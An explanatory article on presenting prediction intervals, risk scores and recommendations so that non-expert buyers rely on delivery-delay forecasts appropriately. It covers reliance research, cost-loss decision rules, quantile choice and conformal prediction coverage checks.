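# How to show prediction intervals and risk rankings so that non-experts rely on them appropriately

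## Predictions, intervals, rankings and reliance

People who act on a statistical model's output often receive it as a prediction interval or a risk ranking. A prediction interval gives a range of plausible outcomes for one case, and a risk ranking sorts many cases by how likely each is to go badly. Most of the people who read them are not statisticians. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, name logistics, procurement and finance among the fields where employees now receive forecasts and rankings from AI systems and must decide whether to accept, modify, verify or reject them.

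A buyer at a manufacturing company might watch about 200 open purchase orders, using a model trained on past deliveries to predict how many days late each order will arrive. One page of the buyer's screen shows each prediction with a prediction interval, another ranks the orders by risk, and each supplier has a summary page. The buyer has time to chase perhaps ten orders a day, and some late orders do far more harm than others. The buyer also knows things that aren't in the model's data, such as that a sales contact has mentioned a broken machine or that a shipment has already cleared customs. The buyer should therefore use the predictions together with this knowledge, rather than always following the predictions or ignoring them.

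### What the screen shows

For a single open order, the outputs might look like this:

| Output | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | A single predicted value | 5 days late (median) |
| Quantile | A value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding | 0.9 quantile: 12 days late |
| Prediction interval | A range that should contain the actual outcome of one case with a stated probability | 80%: from 2 days early to 12 days late |
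| Risk score | A number or category that stands for the predicted chance of a bad outcome | 18% chance of arriving more than 10 days late |
| Rank | The order's position when the list runs from highest risk score to lowest | 31st of 200 |

All of these can come from the same underlying object, a probability for every possible delay. The median is the 0.5 quantile, so the order is as likely to arrive before that point as after it. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles mark the ends of an 80% prediction interval and leave a one-in-ten chance on either side. (Whether 80% of real deliveries do land inside such intervals is a question of coverage, which somebody has to check.)

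A point prediction needs to be labelled as a median or a mean, because the two can be far apart. If five similar orders arrived 0, 1, 2, 3 and 24 days late, their median delay is 2 days and their mean is 6. Delivery data often look like this, with many small delays and a few very long ones, and a buyer who sees only "6 days late" can't tell whether it is a median or a mean.

A risk score depends on the threshold for lateness. The order in the table has an 18% chance of being more than 10 days late and a 50% chance of being more than 5 days late, so a "high risk" badge means little until the buyer knows what counts as late. A ranking leaves out even more information because it doesn't show how much the risks differ. The orders ranked 1st and 2nd might have risks of 90% and 60%, while those ranked 30th and 31st differ by 0.1 percentage points. An order can also move from 31st to 25th overnight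 because six riskier orders were delivered, even though its own risk hasn't changed.

### One order and the average order

A band on a chart can show either a confidence interval or a prediction interval, and people easily confuse the two. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as a supplier's long-run average delay. A prediction interval is a range for one future outcome.

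Suppose the supplier has delivered 196 orders, with a mean delay of 5 days and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of about 5.5 days, and suppose for simplicity that the delays follow a bell curve. The middle 80% of a bell curve reaches 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean. For the next order that gives

5 ± 1.28 × 5.5 ≈ 5 ± 7 days,

or from 2 days early to 12 days late. Uncertainty about the average shrinks with the square root of the number of past orders, so the 80% confidence interval for the average is

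5 ± 1.28 × 5.5 / √196 ≈ 5 ± 0.5 days.

The company therefore knows this supplier's average to within half a day but cannot say whether the next order will be early or nearly two weeks late. Four times as many past orders would halve the width of the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because most of the prediction interval's width comes from the supplier's own irregularity.

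A buyer who takes "4.5 to 5.5 days late" as the range for the next delivery will expect an 80% chance that the delivery falls within it, but under these assumptions the chance is about 7%. The buyer can use this range to judge whether the supplier is slower on average than another, but it is far too narrow for scheduling the production line.

### Following the model too much or too little

Appropriate reliance means following the model when that improves the decision and departing from it when it does not. Over-reliance means following the model when one's own judgment or other information would have been better, and under-reliance means departing from the model when following it would have been better. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses nearly the same definitions, in which a user over-relies by trusting an AI system's inferior performance and under-relies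 by failing to use its superior performance. No override rate is good in itself, because a buyer who changes 30% of the predictions may help or harm the company, depending on which ones they change.

Reliance is a behavior and trust is a feeling, and either can occur without the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust guides the intention to rely, but that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A buyer who says in a survey that the model is mediocre may still work straight down its list every morning.

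The harder part of the definition is "would have been better". Many experiments use the rule that people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this rule leads to contradictions. In several studies, people working with an AI system did worse than the system alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. But scoring the same studies by this rule attributes most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much. The rule is flawed because it scores decisions with hindsight. If the model gives an order a 90% chance of arriving on time and the buyer has no other information, leaving the order alone is sensible, even in the one case in ten when it arrives late.

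Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a hypothetical decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. People over-rely on the model if they side with it in more of their disagreements than this decision-maker would, and under-rely if they side with it in fewer. The comparison also identifies buyers who side with the model in the right share of disagreements but pick the wrong ones, a failure the simple rule doesn't clearly distinguish. It suits delay predictions better too, because "5 days late" is almost never exactly correct and the simple rule doesn't cover near misses.

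Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten score the final decision only against whether the advice was right, and ten also check whether the advice changed the person's mind. Suppose a buyer thinks an order will be on time, the model predicts the same, and the order comes late. The first method counts this as over-reliance, while the second leaves it out because the buyer would have made the same mistake without the model. The second method seems closer to what a company would want to know, but it requires recording what the buyer thought before seeing the prediction.

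### Weight of advice

For numerical predictions, the usual measure of how far people follow a model is the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the model's prediction and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

If the buyer first guesses a delay of 2 days, the model predicts 10 and the buyer settles on 6, the weight is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the buyer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the buyer adopted its prediction. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the prediction. It is negative if the buyer moves away from the prediction and greater than 1 if the buyer overshoots it.

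The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the buyer's errors and the model's errors are independent and neither leans early or late, the most accurate blend gives the model a weight of

B² / (B² + M²),

where B is the typical size of the buyer's error and M that of the model's. Equal accuracy gives 0.5. If the buyer's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the best weight is 0.8. After a phone call to the supplier has cut the buyer's error to half the model's, it is 0.2. Real errors are rarely independent, since the buyer and the model have seen much of the same history, so these figures are a guide only. But they do show why one fixed level of reliance cannot be right for all 200 orders.

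### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Concern about over-reliance came largely from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Researchers called this automation bias, the tendency to use an automated cue as a substitute for checking other available evidence.

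In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished omission errors from commission errors. She had 80 students monitor a simplified flight display, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The instructions warned that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those events on average (omission errors), compared with 0.18 among students working alone. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average (commission errors). Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports similar benefits and harms for medication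 alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. For the buyer, omission errors are probably the greater concern, such as when nobody opens the order ranked 140th although an email about a factory fire is in the inbox.

Psychologists were meanwhile documenting the opposite failure. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants forecast, for example, how well business students had done on their course. Participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts turned out, how their own did, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, and in one task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. Participants who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it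 err, chose it less often. Even among those who had seen the model beat the human, this drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it. People lost much less confidence in a human after seeing the human err.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported results that seemed to point the other way. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise their guesses. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45 in their revised guesses, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The pattern recurred for song rankings and romantic attraction. It did not hold among 70 national security professionals, who discounted advice from any source and were less accurate than lay people when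 the advice came from an algorithm. Experienced buyers may well resemble these professionals more than the online volunteers, but one sample of forecasters in another field is weak evidence for that.

The aversion and appreciation results are consistent once we account for whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues measured reactions before anyone had. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not yet seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. When Logg and colleagues reused one of those tasks without any performance record, 66% of participants chose the model over themselves and 88% chose it over another participant. The second figure is higher because some of what looks like distrust of models is a preference for one's own opinion.

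Appreciation means relying on an algorithm more than on other advisers, so people can show it and still rely on the algorithm too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had pooled the estimates of 314 people, which would justify giving its advice a weight close to 1. Participants gave it 0.34, which was more than the 0.24 they gave a single stranger's advice but still far too little.

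Automation bias occurs in a different situation, when people are busy, checking takes effort and nobody has to write down a first estimate. It does not seem to require a high opinion of the machine. The students in Skitka's study estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%, and still followed its wrong recommendations. So one buyer could plausibly show all three patterns. They might be curious about the new model in the first week, feel contempt for it after it misses a costly delay, and on a busy Friday go quickly through the top ten without opening any of the orders.

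Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people modestly preferred AI (by an average of 0.27 standard deviations) when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. In other cases they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task where people favour AI. Predicting delivery delays looks similar, although a buyer who has dealt with the same supplier for ten years might consider that relationship personal.

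However, people's preferences do not show whether their reliance is deserved. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022) had 288 participants forecast stock prices with help from an algorithm, and told them whether its average error was about 5% or about 18%. Among participants who had no practice round and could freely adjust their forecasts, reliance on the two algorithms did not differ significantly. Across the experiment, people relied on the more accurate algorithm about as much as they should have, but would have forecast better without the less accurate one.

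## Choosing the number the decision needs

A buyer looking at an order that may arrive late usually has to decide either whether to pay to speed it up or which arrival date to give the production planners. Whether to pay is a yes-or-no choice that depends on the chance that the delay will be long enough to do harm. Choosing a date means choosing an amount, which depends on a quantile of the delay. Except in special cases, the median delay is not the right number for either decision, though a designer would naturally show it first. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns readers not to confuse a forecast with a target, a budget, a plan or a decision. It is safer to identify the decision first and then choose the number to show.

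A temperature forecast alone can also mislead road crews about ice. In case studies by the Met Office (2018), Britain's weather service, the forecast minimum road temperature in Norfolk was 3°C, which suggests doing nothing, but the chance of freezing was 10%, enough for crews to stand by. In Herefordshire the forecast minimum was 0.5°C, which suggests treating the roads, but the chance of freezing was 0%.

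### When to pay to prevent a loss

Suppose the buyer can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. Paying costs C whatever happens. Not paying costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL over many such orders. Paying is therefore cheaper on average when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule since the 1960s. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, so it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 10%. The rule produces many false alarms, even when people are right to follow it. When the probability is just over 10%, nearly nine in ten precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

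Palmer and Richardson also compared two kinds of forecast of heavy rain in Europe in the summer of 2014: a single detailed forecast and a probability based on many runs of a weather model. The single forecast was worthless to users with a very low or very high ratio of C to L, who would have done better to act on the long-run frequency of rain. The probability was useful to a much wider range of users. A single forecast gives everyone the same yes or no, which suits only those whose costs match it.

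The rule assumes that paying removes the whole loss. If paying removes only a share s of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (sL). The rule also assumes that the company wants the lowest average cost, but a small company might care more about avoiding one ruinous month. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example with 30 daily forecasts, where the event has a 1-in-30 chance each day and a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on about 8% of the days without an event, while the risk of a very large total loss was lowest when it did so on about 23% of them. A company that cares more about avoiding a very large total loss should therefore act at probabilities somewhat below C / L.

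### Three open orders

Three orders show how much the choice of number matters. The buyer can expedite any of them for a fee of 400, which we assume prevents the entire loss. Each order has some slack, which is the number of days it can be late before it causes harm.

| | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay (days) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% prediction interval (days) | 4 to 8 | −1 to 12 | 2 to 6 |
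| Slack (days) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss if the delay exceeds the slack | 10,000 | 8,000 | 400 |
| Chance of exceeding the slack | 0.5% | 29% | 74% |
| Chance above which the fee pays (400 / loss) | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | about 50 | about 2,300 | about 300 |
| Expedite? | No | Yes | No |

The chances for orders A and C are based on the assumption that delays follow a bell curve. An 80% interval that reaches 2 days either side of the median implies a standard deviation of 2 / 1.28 ≈ 1.56 days. Order A's slack is 4 days above its median, or 2.56 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is about 0.5%. Order B's interval is lopsided, so the table uses a curve with a long right tail, the shifted lognormal. This curve assumes that if you add a constant (here about 2.3 days) to the delay, the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. On that scale, order B's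 slack is 0.56 standard deviations above the median, so the chance of exceeding it is 29%.

Only order B is worth expediting, but it has the shortest median delay. Sorting by median delay gives A-C-B, sorting by the chance of exceeding the slack gives C-B-A, and sorting by expected loss gives B-C-A. Sorting by mean delay still puts A, the least urgent order, first. Order B's long tail raises its mean delay to 4.4 days, which changes the ranking only to A-B-C.

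If the buyer has time for only one order and takes the top of the list, the sort key determines which order is expedited and therefore the expected cost. Doing nothing has an expected cost of about 2,650 across the three orders. Expediting A raises this to 3,000 and expediting C raises it to 2,750, while expediting B cuts it to 750. Expected loss works as a sort key here because the fee and its effect are the same for every order. Where they differ, the list should be sorted by the expected saving minus the fee. The largest estimates on any sorted list also tend to be too high, which is a problem for the ranking page.

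The 80% intervals alone would have been enough for some of these decisions. Order B's slack lies between its median and the upper end of its interval, so the chance that the delay exceeds the slack is between 10% and 50%. The fee is worth paying when that chance is above 5%, so the buyer should expedite B whatever the exact shape of the curve. But order A's slack lies above its interval, which shows only that the chance is below 10%, and the fee for A is worth paying above 4%. The decision for A therefore depends on how well the model predicts rare long delays, which an 80% interval doesn't show.

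The loss figures can be rough. At a 29% chance, the fee for order B is worth paying if the loss would be more than about 1,400, so an estimate of 8,000 could be more than five times too high without changing the decision. A company that hesitates to put a price on a stopped production line may only need to decide whether it would cost more than 1,400.

### How many days to allow

The planners instead need to decide how many days after the due date to schedule the first use of the parts. People and machines wait if the parts arrive later than that, and the parts take up space and tie up cash if they arrive earlier.

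Suppose each day short costs u and each day early costs e, and let F be the chance that the delay is no longer than the current allowance. Adding one more day to the allowance saves u if the delay turns out longer, which has probability 1 − F, and costs e otherwise. Another day is worth adding as long as (1 − F)u is greater than Fe, so the best allowance is the point where

F = u / (u + e).

If a day short costs twice as much as a day early, this is 2 / 3, and the planners should use the 67th percentile of the delay. Equal costs give the median. For the three orders, the allowances are:

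| Cost of a day short compared with a day early | Percentile | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 6 days | 2 days | 4 days |
| Twice as much | 67th | 6.7 days | 4.1 days | 4.7 days |
| Nine times as much | 90th | 8 days | 12 days | 6 days |

Order B needs the shortest allowance if a day short costs twice as much as a day early, but by far the longest if it costs nine times as much. So a screen can't show one correct "planning delay" until someone has specified those costs.

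Inventory managers know this as the newsvendor problem. In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a baker spends 10 cents on each bagel and sells it for $1.50, so the baker misses out on $1.40 for each bagel short and loses 10 cents for each one left over. The ratio is 1.40 / 1.50, or about 93%. If forecast demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make 618 bagels rather than 500. The chapter notes that the cost of running short is harder to estimate, and that managers sometimes react by demanding a service level such as 99.99%. By the formula above, that makes sense only if running short is 9,999 times as costly as having too much.

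Choosing a single point prediction implies a judgment about how much different errors matter. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) sets out the standard results. The mean is the best single forecast if the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and another quantile if errors in one direction are penalized more heavily. The mean is also practical for totals, because the expected number of days lost across all 200 orders is the sum of their mean delays. Medians don't add up in this way.

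### Why a range may not improve the decision

Showing an interval may not be enough to help people decide. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the event happens, translates directly into a decision, whereas a set or range of possible outcomes leaves the user to choose a strategy for acting on it. One strategy is to prepare for the worst outcome in the range. With the three orders, that would mean expediting both B and C, since both intervals extend past the slack, even though expediting C costs 100 more than it saves on average.

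Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, tested whether people can use a range to make a good decision. Participants chose how much of each product to produce to meet the next week's demand. Each unit short cost either twice or half as much as each unit left over. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval. The intervals did not improve their decisions, and people given intervals adjusted less to the unequal costs than people given a point forecast.

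A likely reason is that none of the displays marked the best production level. When one kind of error costs twice as much as the other, that level is the 67th or the 33rd percentile of demand, depending on which error costs more. If demand follows a bell curve, the 67th percentile lies about 64% of the way from the middle to the upper end of a 50% interval, but only 22% of the way for a 95% interval. Few people could find that point by eye. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for using intervals, and calculate that applying it to 85% intervals would have led to nearly optimal decisions. Showing the 67th percentile itself seems even simpler, at least where the software has the cost figures.

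People also tend to choose numbers too close to the average. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) reviews experiments in which people ordered too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, probably because they started from average demand and did not adjust far enough. Liu and colleagues then gave the task to three language models that are now old. All three showed the same pattern, and GPT-4's orders were up to 70% further from the best order than people's were. The biases persisted even when the models had the correct formula. A few lines of code can calculate a quantile, so there is little reason to leave this step to a person or a language model.

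Extra material can even make decisions worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six products. Demand varied randomly around a constant 125 units. For each product, the students forecast the next week's demand, stated how confident they were that it would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how much to produce, with a total capacity of 750 units. One group had only the charts. The other two also read one optimistic and one pessimistic short story about each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

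| | Charts only | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Average chance of meeting a product's demand in full | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 units on the same charts, and the highest possible expected sales were 696 units. The students with scenarios did worse than those without, and all three groups did worse than the software. The scenarios did not make the students more aware of uncertainty either. Nearly all of them were far too confident, with or without scenarios, and they hardly allowed for demand being twice as variable for some products as for others.

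Goodwin and colleagues attributed the harm to how students reacted to the last point on each chart. Students forecast too high when the last week's demand was above average and too low when it was below. Scenarios strengthened this tendency. For the steadier products, each unit by which the last week's demand exceeded the average raised the forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them. The students seem to have believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest movement and discounted the other. When the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the software's but kept the student's adjustment for production, the groups no longer differed significantly. This suggests that the scenarios harmed the students' forecasts, not the way they turned forecasts into production plans.

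These scenarios were stories without numbers, and the students saw no statistical forecast, so the result is weak evidence about prediction intervals. It is more relevant to a screen that adds "best case" and "worst case" commentary to each order. A buyer whose last delivery from a supplier came late might take the worst case as confirmation that the next one will be late too. The buyer might not notice any harm, since the students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness.

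### When a plain recommendation is enough

If the software has the fee, the slack and the loss, it could print "expedite" beside order B instead of the numbers. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, compared this kind of advice with probabilities. In the first experiment, 304 students managed road salting for 120 simulated winter days. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Every student saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw a recommendation that followed the best policy exactly.

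Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw only the temperature lost an average of $330 more per decision than the best policy would have. Those given the recommendation lost $293 more, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and those given the two forms of probability lost $223 and $205 more. Among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, the type of display made no significant difference.

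The recommendation was correct by the cost-loss rule, but it often looked wrong. It called for salt on 42 of 60 days, and the roads did not freeze on 25 of those 42. Students followed it for three days on average before giving up. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation to some students and the long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation significantly improved their decisions or their trust.

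However, the students who saw probabilities did not apply the cost-loss rule either. Of the 155 who had a percentage or frequency, only two reported comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who described a cutoff typically salted at around 30%, well above the rule's 17% threshold. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students with probabilities salted less often than those without, presumably because a 20% chance seems too small to act on. A recommendation may help most on days near the threshold. In the second experiment, students with plain advice made the wrong choice on 35% of those days, and students who saw only a temperature did so on 41%.

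The evidence on combining a recommendation with a probability is mixed. LeClerc found that students given both did better than those given only a temperature, and concluded that the combination worked best, but the experiment had no group with probabilities alone. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reported that adding a recommendation to a probability brought no further gain. The case for adding a probability to a recommendation is stronger. In a later experiment with 388 students, LeClerc found that those given both advice and the chance of freezing made better decisions and followed the advice more than those given advice alone.

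Issuing fewer recommendations can also make people more likely to follow them. Roulston and Smith (2004) showed mathematically that if false alarms make people ignore warnings, the best warning threshold is higher than C / L. LeClerc's later experiment partly supports this. Based on cost alone, the best threshold was 20%, but students' decisions improved as the threshold for advice rose from 10% to 30%, and worsened at 40%. For a buyer who sees the screen every day, it seems better to keep the correct threshold and show the probability, because a higher threshold would miss some orders that are worth the fee.

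A plain recommendation suits frequent, low-value, yes-or-no decisions where the software has all the relevant information and the buyer has little time. It is less suitable when the buyer knows something the software doesn't, because it doesn't show the figures that this knowledge would change. Suppose a colleague has found a substitute part, so a late delivery of order B would now cost 1,000 instead of 8,000. The expected loss falls to about 290 and the fee is no longer worth paying, but a buyer who sees only "expedite" can't work this out. A recommendation also doesn't show how close the decision was. Orders A and C would both be marked "do not expedite", but if the fee fell to 250, only C would be worth expediting.

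One line of text can avoid most of this: "Expedite: 29% chance of missing the production date, at a loss of 8,000. The 400 fee is worth paying if the chance is above 5%." A buyer in a hurry can stop at the first word, and one who has heard about the substitute part can see which number to correct.

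## Checking that the intervals hold before showing them

The decision to expedite order B depended on a 29% chance of a harmful delay, and the order's longest planning allowance came from the upper end of an 80% interval. Both numbers are misleading if the model's stated probabilities are wrong, and a buyer can't tell that from the screen. When Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026) tested delivery forecasts on an online retailer's orders in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, one model's 90% intervals contained only 60% of the actual outcomes. A company can find such errors before anyone uses the screen by making predictions for past orders and counting how many arrived inside their intervals.

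### How delay models produce intervals

Most delay models are trained to minimize their errors and predict a single number. Quantile regression changes the penalty for errors. If the penalty for each day the prediction is too low is nine times the penalty for each day it is too high, the best prediction is the 90th percentile, for the same reason that the planners' allowance was. Training the model once for the 10th percentile and once for the 90th gives an 80% interval.

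An ensemble consists of many models, each trained on a different sample of past orders. The spread of their predictions shows how much the result depends on the sample, but it leaves out the ordinary variation between deliveries, so an interval based only on this spread is far too narrow. A quantile random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, avoids this by taking quantiles of the actual delays of the past orders that its trees group with the new one.

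Other models estimate a probability for every possible outcome. *Mind the Long Tail*, by Amiri Elyasi, Kirchdorfer and Stuckenschmidt (2026), uses a survival model, which divides the future into periods and predicts the chance that a case finishes in each one if it hasn't finished before then. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (2026) simulates many possible continuations of a case and uses the spread of their finishing times. On ten sets of business records, its estimates of remaining time were better calibrated than those of the other methods compared.

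Many studies still report only point predictions. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation*, predicted how long 106,403 pipe sections for a South Korean shipbuilder would take to procure. Their model had an average error of 4.7 days, compared with 6.0 for the best earlier method. The error more than doubled without time-stamped records of each procurement step. But a planner who sees one of these predictions can't tell whether it is likely to be off by 2 days or by 20 days.

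Overall accuracy can also make a weak model look good or a useful one look poor. *SynDelay* (Xu, Long and Brintrup, 2025) tested three standard models on sorting synthetic retail deliveries into early, on time and late. The models were right in 57.2% to 57.5% of cases, slightly less often than a rule that always answered "late" (57.7%). Yet when one of them predicted "late", it was right 88% of the time, so its warnings were more reliable than its overall accuracy suggests.

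Long delays are the hardest to predict. Amiri Elyasi and colleagues studied 14 sets of business records. In one set, some travel expense claims took up to 100 days to finish, but a standard model never predicted more than 35 days. Some of this error is unavoidable, because cases picked for having turned out late will mostly have had predictions that were too low. The researchers then used estimates from a survival model, including the widths of its 80% and 90% intervals, as inputs to a second model that flagged cases likely to run unusually long. On average, the second model caught 61% of these cases, compared with 21% for a model without this information, and 42% of its warnings were correct, compared with 38%. The second model also differed in other ways, so the intervals may not explain the whole gain.

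### Two reasons for a wide interval

Two orders can have equally wide intervals for different reasons. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from variation in the process itself, as with the supplier that has 196 past deliveries and a standard deviation of 5.5 days, and would remain even with more data. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as with a new supplier that has delivered three times, and would shrink as deliveries accumulate.

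What counts as random variation depends on which data the model has. Without factory data, the effects of a broken machine at the supplier's factory are counted as random variation, but the buyer can find out about the breakdown with a phone call.

A coverage check doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Hullman and colleagues point out that using past data to correct a model's probabilities gives users no estimate of how far the probability for a particular case may be from the truth. Showing the number of comparable past orders beside the interval therefore helps.

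### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with a known average coverage, using the model's own past errors. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a 90% target:

1. Set aside 99 past orders and train the model on the others.
2. Predict the delay of each of the 99, using only what the company knew at the time.
3. Measure how far each prediction was from the actual delay, ignoring the direction, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
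4. Take the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 9 days.
5. For a new order, show the prediction plus and minus 9 days. A prediction of 5 days late gives an interval from 4 days early to 14 days late.

The 90th smallest is the right one because the new order will have an error too, which makes 100 errors in total. If the new order comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. In general, with n held-out orders and target coverage c, the analyst takes the error at position

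c × (n + 1), rounded up.

For a 90% target, this position lies beyond the end of the list if there are fewer than nine held-out orders, so the method can't give a finite interval.

The argument requires the held-out orders and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. It doesn't require a bell curve or an accurate model, though a poor model gets wide intervals. The 90% is an average over many possible sets of held-out orders. With one set of 99, the coverage of future orders will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and with one set of 999, it will typically be within about 1.

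Two variations suit delays better. One keeps the direction of each error and uses the 5th and 95th smallest of the 99 errors, which leaves a 5% chance of an outcome beyond each end and lets the interval reach further on the late side. The other adjusts intervals from a quantile regression, as *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) describes. The analyst measures how far each past outcome fell outside its interval, using negative distances for outcomes inside, and moves both ends of every new interval outward by the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is negative, the intervals shrink. Unlike the basic version, this one keeps wider intervals for orders that are harder to predict.

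Ye and colleagues compared several methods on the same final test period:

| Method | Outcomes inside 90% intervals | Average width (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, uncorrected | 60.0% | 2.7 |
| Classifier with corrected probabilities | 83.5% | 3.0 |
| Quantile random forest | 92.3% | 2.6 |
| Split conformal | 90.7% | 3.4 |
| Split conformal, grouped by predicted delay | 91.5% | 3.0 |

The quantile random forest had the narrowest intervals and the highest coverage, but its 80% intervals covered 87.6% of orders, and its individual quantiles were much less accurate than those of the conformal methods. That may be partly because delays in whole days produce many ties, which the researchers' measure counts against a model. The conformal methods came close to the target at every level tested. The researchers used data on parcels sent to consumers and removed orders that arrived more than 10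 days early or late, so a manufacturer should expect wider intervals and needs to run its own check.

### When 90% overall hides 70% somewhere

Good average coverage can hide poor coverage for some orders. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 past orders with 90% intervals:

| | Orders | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large suppliers | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Small suppliers | 200 | 140 | 70% |
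| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Small suppliers account for a fifth of the orders but 60 of the 100 misses. A buyer who trusts the 90% label will see these suppliers' orders fall outside the interval three times as often as expected.

The usual remedy is to run the conformal procedure separately for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Suppose the single interval extends 10 days either side of the prediction, and errors within each group follow a bell curve. Achieving 90% coverage in both groups would then narrow the large suppliers' intervals to 8.4 days either side and widen the small suppliers' to 15.9. The average over all orders would fall only from 10 days to 9.9.

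The average width is therefore a poor measure of how much wider the intervals must be for some cases, as *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) also warns. In one of its datasets, grouping reduced the average width from 94 to 78 units at matched coverage, while intervals in the top quarter of cases were about 2.7 times as wide as in the bottom quarter. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions for Alzheimer's patients. A standard method gave too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups. The paper's own method typically gave intervals 1.2 times as wide as those from pooled data, but 2.1 times as wide for patients with high scores on a dementia scale.

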